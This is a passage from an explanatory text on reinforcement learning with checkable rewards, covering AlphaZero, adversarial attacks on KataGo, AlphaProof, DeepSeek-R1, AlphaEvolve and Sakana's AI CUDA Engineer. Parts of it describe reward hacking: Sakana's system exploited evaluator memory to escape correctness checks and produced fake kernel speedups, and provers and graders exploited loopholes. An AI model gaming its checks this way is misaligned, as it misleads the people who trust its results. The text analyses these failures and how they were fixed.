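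Backgammon had provided a precedent. In the late 1980s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a program called Neurogammon on 400 games he had played against himself, using his moves as the correct answers. Neurogammon reached an intermediate level. For its successor, TD-Gammon, he kept the hand-designed inputs but had the program learn by playing against itself. By 1993, after 1.5 million games, it played just below the level of the world's best human players, and experts adopted some of its unusual opening moves.

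In 2018 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a program called AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. The main change to the reward was to count a draw as 0. They trained a separate copy for each game and matched it against a leading program:

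| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games |

The training times are short partly because 5,000 specialized chips generated the games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

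### Why the result was enough

Few tasks suit this method as well as board games. Their rules are exact, so a program can always compute which moves are legal, what position follows each one and who has won. The search needs this information to look ahead. Games also take almost no computation to simulate, so a program can play millions of them. A person who played ten games a day would need about 8,000 years to play the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run.

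Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength throughout training. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little about which moves were better, just as eight wrong answers provide no signal for the group update. When a program plays itself, one side always wins, however weak or strong it is.

The reward matches the true objective, since DeepMind wanted a program that wins at Go. AlphaGo Zero earned the same +1 for winning by half a point as by fifty, so it had no reason to give up a safe win for a larger score. The designers still had to adjust the scoring, because people often stop a game early and agree on which stones count as captured. A program cannot score such a position without that agreement, so AlphaGo Zero trained under stricter rules written for computers.

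In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis wrote that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They hoped similar methods could be applied to other structured problems. DeepMind later used the same approach in a system that finds mathematical proofs, and Silver came to argue that experience should replace human data across AI.

### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

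Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, which also learned from wins and losses but played only against fixed copies of KataGo. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. A new program would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so they started the adversary against early versions and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

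The first adversary exploited the computer scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Human players would usually agree to remove such stones, but under the rules KataGo had trained on, the territory did not count while the stones remained, so KataGo lost the game. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

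They repeated the training against this patched version and found a more serious attack. The new adversary builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has many chances to save it, but typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture, often until the last move.

The cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any person. Even when it searched ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, which was trained with about 14% as much computing power as KataGo.

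People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games online against a top-ranked KataGo program. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo a handicap of nine free stones at the start of the game.

In ordinary play, the best human players need a handicap against KataGo. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin used a long opening sequence to reduce the open space on the board and protect his lead.

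Losing the ring in the cyclic attack loses the game, and KataGo's reward counts this correctly, so the reward was not at fault. But KataGo trained against copies of itself, and a copy that has not learned to attack a ring will not take advantage when its opponent leaves one exposed. In theory, an idealized form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and actual training covers only a tiny part of them.

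### Defenses against the cyclic attack

Adding the missing experience did not fully solve the problem. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

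*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. By then KataGo had trained on many more cyclic positions, but a new adversary that built a larger ring won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary used an unrelated trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and then be unable to recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

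For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary, trained against this final version, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

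The third defense changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and estimated that it played at the level of top human players. A retrained version of the cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games. The type of network is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the weakness, and the researchers consider self-play a likely cause.

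The defenses increased the computing power needed for attacks but did not stop them. The defended programs had trained on many rings and still lost to new shapes, though people find the differences between these shapes minor. This suggests that the problem is not only a lack of experience. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents or against many more attacks, but finding attacks is slow. In the nine-round defense, finding them took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

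### Diplomacy and other people's conventions

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and all give their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk. One player's army can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as a mix of teamwork and betrayal. It presents DipNet, an agent trained on more than 150,000 human games.

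*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without any human data. Self-play worked even though a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. In a two-player version of the game, DORA played 26 games against top human players and won all 13 in which it played Austria, the stronger side. Its average score across the 26 games was 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. Like KataGo, DORA had weaknesses, and a program trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of games.

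For the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be about 14.3%. One of the agents, SearchBot, plans its moves with the help of a network trained on human games. The "human-guided" agent in the table learned through self-play, but during training it could choose only among moves proposed by a network trained on human games.

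| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Human-guided agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-guided agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was strong among copies of itself but scored below an equal share among copies of SearchBot. It scored higher, 22.8%, against six copies of the weaker DipNet, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against them. DORA also did poorly among copies from a second run of its own training, so human data was not the only source of the mismatch. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run had probably settled on a different equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

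In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose self-play finds an equilibrium in which player A uses strategy A* and player B uses B*. If B switches to any other strategy, B cannot do better, so A cannot do worse:

A's result from (A*, B) ≥ A's result from (A*, B*), for every strategy B

A* is therefore safe against any opponent, including people whose habits A has never encountered. KataGo's losses show that real programs fall short of such a strategy, but winning is still enough of a signal to find one.

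This reasoning fails when players can gain by working together. Suppose two allies can attack from the north or the south, and each earns 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Either shared choice is an equilibrium. An agent trained by self-play may settle on the north, where it earns the full reward and has no incentive to change. If it then joins an ally who always attacks from the south, it earns nothing. The reward still measures exactly what the designer wants, but the best action depends on a convention, and games among copies of one agent cannot show which convention other people use. Self-play can still work in some games with more than two players, and it had already produced a superhuman program for six-player poker.

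*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) gives the example that agents that learned to communicate only by interacting with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Its solution for Diplomacy was to train an agent, Diplodocus, to seek reward while penalizing it for moving too far from a model of human play. In a 200-game tournament with people, including experts, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

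## Mathematics rewarded by a proof checker

Like Go, mathematics has a test of success that doesn't depend on expert opinion. A program can check every step of a proof written in enough detail, so designers can train a system on theorems they can't prove themselves. A prover also has no opponent, and a valid proof stays valid no matter who challenges it, so the weakness that let amateurs beat KataGo has no direct counterpart here.

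### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians write proofs for each other and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A *formal proof* leaves out nothing. Its author writes the theorem and the proof in a language with exact rules, such as Lean, and a program called the kernel confirms that each step follows. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a one-line example. The theorem is

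∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P

It means that for any two statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. This is a complete proof of it:

fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩

The proof is a function that takes a proof of P (called hp) and a proof of Q (called hq) and returns them in the opposite order. The theorem requires a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and the kernel confirms that the function returns that. If the function had kept the original order, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

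For longer proofs, people usually give Lean commands called *tactics*, each of which changes what remains to be proved. To show that some prime number is larger than n, one might start with

let p := minFac (n! + 1)

This tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so p must be larger than n. Lean can check this argument, but someone has to think of the tactic.

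The checker described earlier, which accepted 5% of wrong answers, became almost useless once right answers were rare. Lean's kernel is built to accept no wrong proofs, so a proof it accepts once in a million attempts is as reliable as one it accepts every time.

The designer still has to close some loopholes around the kernel. For convenience, Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but a system in training could use it to finish any proof. Hubert and colleagues' software rejects tactics that use it. A final check also confirms that each proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, since a system that could add its own axioms could prove anything.

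### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024. Hubert and colleagues describe it as an adaptation of AlphaZero in which the position is what remains to be proved and a move is a tactic. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search uses both to decide which lines of proof to explore.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. A penalty for each step can teach a system to give up early, as it did with the gridworld models that walked into the water. AlphaProof can't give up early because an attempt ends only when Lean verifies a result or the computing budget runs out, and the network doesn't train on failed attempts.

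When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, AlphaProof counts only the part with the longest proof. If one part needs three more tactics and another needs five, the value is −5, not −8. This encourages the system to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, AlphaProof started with a good deal of human knowledge. Its network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library.

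AlphaProof also needed theorems to practice on. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a prover needs many different problems, and people had written few of them in Lean. Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems written in ordinary language, and it turned about 1 million of them into 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them. During training, it tried to either prove or disprove each statement, chosen at random, and a verified result was valid even if the statement no longer matched the original problem.

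Training then repeated three steps:

1. The program picked a statement, favoring those that AlphaProof had not tried or had solved only some of the time.
2. AlphaProof searched until it found a proof or disproof or used up its budget. The budget grew after repeated failures.
3. The network learned to predict the tactics in the successful attempts and the number of steps that had remained at each point.

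The checker thus decided which of AlphaProof's own attempts the network would imitate. One training example in ten still came from Mathlib.

AlphaProof trains again while it works on the hardest problems. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each one, such as special cases, generalizations and intermediate results that might help, and AlphaProof practices on these along with the original. It would learn nothing from the original alone, because a problem it never solves yields no proof to imitate, but it can solve some of the variants.

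Hubert and colleagues tested this on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and the Putnam, a contest for US and Canadian undergraduates. The Olympiad set left out geometry because Mathlib did not cover it well enough. Computing time is the average per problem on Google's AI chips.

| Method | Computing time | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
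|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even with the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the Olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

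At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, and became the first AI entry to reach medal level. AlphaProof's three included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof had advantages over the contestants, since experts translated the problems into Lean by hand and it took two or three days to find each solution.

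Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. It eliminated 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

### Rewarding the final answer

Few problems come with a formal statement, but many come with a known answer that a program can compare with the model's. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this simpler signal to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain that they skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because they suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

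The model received equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. An answer counted as correct if it matched the known answer or, for programming problems, passed a set of tests. The reward did not depend on how the model reached its answer.

DeepSeek trained the model with group relative policy optimization, the method from the first section that scores each answer against the average of its group. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. When all 16 get the same format reward and only one is right, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. If 15 are right, each of those gets about +0.26 and the wrong one gets about −3.9. The method therefore gives the most weight to rare correct answers on hard questions and rare wrong answers on easy ones.

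The training program then adjusts the model to increase the average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D

Here Aᵢ is the answer's advantage, and ρᵢ is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The "clip" function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, there would be no further gain from raising a right answer's probability by more than 20% in one round of updates, which would limit how much one lucky answer could change the model. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β, set at 0.001, keeps the penalty for moving small. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which let the model move much further over the 10,400-step run.

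The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the training did not directly reward any of this.

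The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, because neither reward discouraged this. For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added thousands of readable examples and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward made the answers easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

A reward for matching answers, unlike one from a proof checker, works only on questions that somebody has already answered. The model can still find a better method than its designers would have used.

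### New ability or better odds

Guo and colleagues concluded that the base model they started from already had substantial potential for complex reasoning. So training may only have made the model more likely to do what it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared base models with versions trained on *verifiable rewards*, meaning rewards that a checker computes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

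pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model has this 1% success rate on each of two problems, and training raises the rate to 80% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The model's average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 40%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

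Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, one base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in a mathematics benchmark than its trained version did.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the mathematics results, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions it got right, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

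Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training can make some problems solvable even when the total number of solvable problems falls. They followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. The evidence for gains is weaker than it seems, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

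Chen and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. A model that solves a problem at least once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it in 256, so more training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, that score rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so even when every answer in a group was wrong, training moved the model away from those answers.

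In *ProRL* (2025), a team at the chip company NVIDIA trained a small model for longer, running more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Longer training alone doesn't explain this result. When Chen and colleagues increased ordinary training on a single set of mathematics problems from 5 passes to 20, the one-attempt score barely changed and the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

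Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a larger gain by adding a teacher model. They found problems at the edge of each model's ability, trained the model on the teacher's solutions to a few of them, and then resumed training with rewards. Three rounds of this raised the 256-attempt score an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The reward alone doesn't explain the gain, because the teacher supplied some of the missing knowledge. Yue and colleagues had also found that imitating a stronger model expands the range of problems a model can solve.

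AlphaProof provides evidence from a different kind of training. After its main training, it solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with 300 steps of search. Earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search, so the training did more than speed up the search.

One explanation is that a model can solve new problems by getting better at familiar steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training combines simpler tasks the base model could already do into solutions it lacked. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly count the problem as unsolvable. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem on more than a third of its attempts.

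In 2026, AI systems solved open problems that had no written solution to copy. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

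These results show that AI systems can go beyond what any mathematician has written down, but not which part of the training made that possible. Before crediting the rewards, researchers would have to test the base models on the same problems with the same number of attempts. The detailed training methods described above are those of AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which are older systems.

### Proving the wrong statement

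Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Hubert and colleagues found errors of this kind in two public benchmarks. In miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, some statements were false as written and others had contradictory assumptions. They also found mistranslated problems in PutnamBench, the source of their Putnam problems. They tested on a corrected version of miniF2F, and the errors in PutnamBench have also been fixed.

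Contradictory assumptions are especially harmful because any conclusion follows from them. If a translator writes that x is greater than 3 and less than 2, a prover can use the contradiction to earn the full reward without doing any of the intended mathematics. Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0, and a translator who picks the wrong type of number may change the problem without noticing.

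Google DeepMind's translator correctly formalized 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on its first try, but only a third of those in combinatorics. People have trouble with this too. At the end of the first day, the experts still hadn't managed to formalize one of the 2024 combinatorics problems.

To improve the translator, the researchers used AlphaProof to try to prove that the translations were equivalent to ones written by experts. This works only if an expert has already translated the problem. For a new theorem, someone who understands the question has to read the formal statement, though this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

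Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Lean accepts proofs of endless true statements that no mathematician would care about. AlphaProof's training program ranked problems by "interestingness", but it counted a problem as interesting if the system had not tried it much or solved it only some of the time. This measured the problem's usefulness for practice, not its value to mathematics. Hubert and colleagues describe mathematical taste as an open research question.

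### Grading written proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and many theorems have no final answer to match. When a problem does have one, a model can reach it through bad reasoning and still earn the full reward. DeepSeek instead trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, using a language model that reads and grades whole proofs.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. DeepSeek therefore trained the grader for DeepSeekMath-V2 in several stages.

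First, experts scored a set of proofs written by an AI model. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a mostly sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score, with a reward of

1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

A grader that gave 1 to a proof the expert had scored 0.5 would earn a reward of 0.5. Because this reward depends only on the score, the grader can score a bad proof correctly and still invent the flaws it reports. DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real and made that model's verdict part of the grader's reward.

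The prover then trained on the grader's scores. It also had to assess its own proof and received a higher reward when the assessment was accurate. Reporting a gap could therefore score better than calling a flawed proof complete, and the reward encouraged the prover to fix problems before submitting.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and experts took longer to score its proofs. DeepSeek had the grader examine each new proof many times and used further checks to confirm any flaws it reported. A proof received a low score if enough of the confirmed reports agreed, and it counted as correct if no reported flaw was confirmed. DeepSeek trained the next grader on these automatic labels, which entirely replaced the experts' labels in the last rounds.

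With a large computing budget, DeepSeekMath-V2 reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. Unlike a proof checker's kernel, its grader cannot guarantee that a proof is correct. Repeated checks catch a mistake that the grader notices only some of the time, but if the grader never notices it, the flawed proof enters the training data as correct. Any reward based on a model's agreement with itself carries this risk.

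## Algorithms, proteins and forecasts rewarded by measurement

A measurement made outside the model avoids this risk. For many practical problems, nobody knows the best answer, but people can still tell how good a particular answer is. For example, researchers can test whether a protein binds to its target without knowing how to design a better one.

Measurements also distinguish between imperfect answers. A timing test can show that one slow program is slightly faster than another, and a system can improve through a series of such small steps. Lean, by contrast, rejects every invalid proof, so a prover that never succeeds gets no guidance from it.

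### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by changing them and measuring the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

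1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It shows them and their scores to a language model, which proposes changes to the code.
3. It applies the changes, and the evaluator scores the new program.
4. It adds the program and its score to the database.

Better programs are more likely to become starting points, as in natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator a "fitness function" for this reason. The database also preserves some variety, because a search that always continued from the current best program could get stuck on one idea. To save computing time, the evaluator can begin with easy tests and run the slower ones only on programs that do well.

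AlphaEvolve uses a score to guide a search, not to train a policy. The group update described earlier uses scores to change the model's parameters, so the model may also do better on other problems. AlphaEvolve leaves its language models, two versions of Gemini, unchanged. It stores all its progress in a database, and each new problem starts with a new database. But the search needs only thousands of model outputs, and it produces code that engineers can read.

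Novikov and colleagues tested how much the search contributes by giving the model the same starting program every time. The results were worse on both mathematical problems they tried, for the same amount of computing, so the model's own knowledge doesn't explain all of the system's success.

Search and training raise the same problem for the designer, since both favor whatever scores well. Writing the evaluator can be hard even when the goal is clear. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated constraints and adjusting the scoring until it led to valid solutions.

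### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual way of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

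AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but people could not apply them to blocks, which is how a small saving grows. For 16-by-16 matrices, the new method takes 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications and the old one 2,401. If a method takes r multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices, repeated use on n-by-n matrices takes about

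n^(log₄ r)

The exponent is about 2.807 when r is 49 and 2.792 when r is 48.

AlphaEvolve started with a standard search program and evolved it to search for methods, rather than writing a method directly. Each program's score depended on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. Because these programs work with decimals, their results might be only approximately right. The evaluator rounded every number to the nearest whole or half before checking the method, so that only exact methods counted.

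AlphaEvolve beat the best known matrix multiplication method for 14 matrix sizes. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593.

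For very large matrices, theorists already knew methods with a much lower exponent, about 2.37, so the 48-multiplication method set no record there.

AlphaEvolve's score also can't show how close a method is to the best possible one. It ranks a method that uses 48 multiplications above one that uses 49, but failing to find a method that uses 47, however many times, doesn't prove that none exists. When Novikov and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody knew the minimum even for 3-by-3 matrices, where AlphaEvolve only matched the best known count of 23.

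### Savings at Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, where a wrong answer could disrupt services or damage a model in training. In each case, its engineers had some assurance that a high-scoring change would also be correct.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result | What kept it correct |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | The rule only ranks machines that can already run the job |
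| How a matrix multiplication is split into pieces | Sped up the operation by 23% on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1% | The change leaves the mathematical operation alone |
| Low-level code for attention, the central operation in a transformer | Sped up the operation by 32% | Tests on random inputs, then confirmation by human experts |
| A circuit in an AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Verification and review by the chip's designers |

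The scheduling rule is short enough to work through. For each machine that could take a job, let c be the share of its free processing capacity that the job needs and m the share of its free memory. The rule's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A job that needs half of a machine's free processing capacity and half of its free memory gets a score of −3, while one that needs 20% of the free processing capacity and 80% of the free memory gets −5.25. The scheduler favors higher scores, so it tends to avoid machines where the job would use up one resource and leave the other idle.

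AlphaEvolve found the rule with a simulator based on past workloads. A rule could do well there by fitting those workloads too closely, so Google tested AlphaEvolve's rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deployment, measurements across Google's machines confirmed the saving. Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning for this task because its rule performed better and was easier to understand and debug.

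The circuit result is less impressive than the others, since other design software caught the same unnecessary bits later in the process.

### The CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, three months before AlphaEvolve, Sakana AI announced a similar system called the AI CUDA Engineer. It wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on Nvidia's chips, and used an evolutionary search to make them faster. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company compared its kernels with plain PyTorch, a standard library for AI.

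People who tried the kernels soon found problems. According to *Sakana walks back claims*, one user on X measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle error in Sakana's code. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited how the evaluation code handled memory, sometimes to escape the correctness check.

This kind of exploit is possible when, for example, an evaluator computes the right answer first and leaves it in memory. A kernel can then pass the test extremely quickly by returning the stored answer without computing anything.

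Sakana researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the wider problem in a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for kernels written by language models. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a few of these can distort an average. If 99 kernels ran 1.5 times as fast and one had a fake speedup of 100 times, the average would be about 2.5 times.

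Many of these exploits needed no access to the evaluator's memory. KernelBench tested each task on inputs of a single size, so a kernel could pass without working on any other size. Some tasks had outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could exceed them. If a check allows an error of 0.00001 and every correct output is smaller than that, a kernel that always returns zero passes. Other tasks gave nearly the same output for different random inputs, or included steps that a kernel could skip without changing the result.

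Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark with varied inputs and several ways of measuring time. They also had language models screen each new kernel for errors. The models were right only 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, so they would be poor graders on their own. Kernels that passed the screening still had to pass tests on a real chip, so the screening mainly saved time on kernels that would have failed. On the new benchmark, the best speedups were about 2.5 times.

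Other researchers now treat the original kernels with caution. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports a comparison with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel for gaming and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

Timing a program is a very objective measurement, and the clock in Sakana's tests may well have been accurate. The mistake was in what Sakana's system was allowed to change. Google's scheduling rule could only rank suitable machines, and a bad ranking would waste resources without breaking anything. Sakana's system wrote whole programs, so the correctness check had to reject every fast program that did the wrong thing. Coding agents in general present the same difficulty.

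### Protein binding in the laboratory

Some measurements take days and give uncertain results. AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator that runs automatically, so Novikov and colleagues left out tasks that require manual experiments. Designing a protein to bind a chosen target can be such a task, because someone may have to make the protein and test it in a laboratory.

Binding can be used to evaluate a model without being its training reward. A laboratory might test a few designs from the finished model, but if binding were the reward, the laboratory would have to test designs throughout training.

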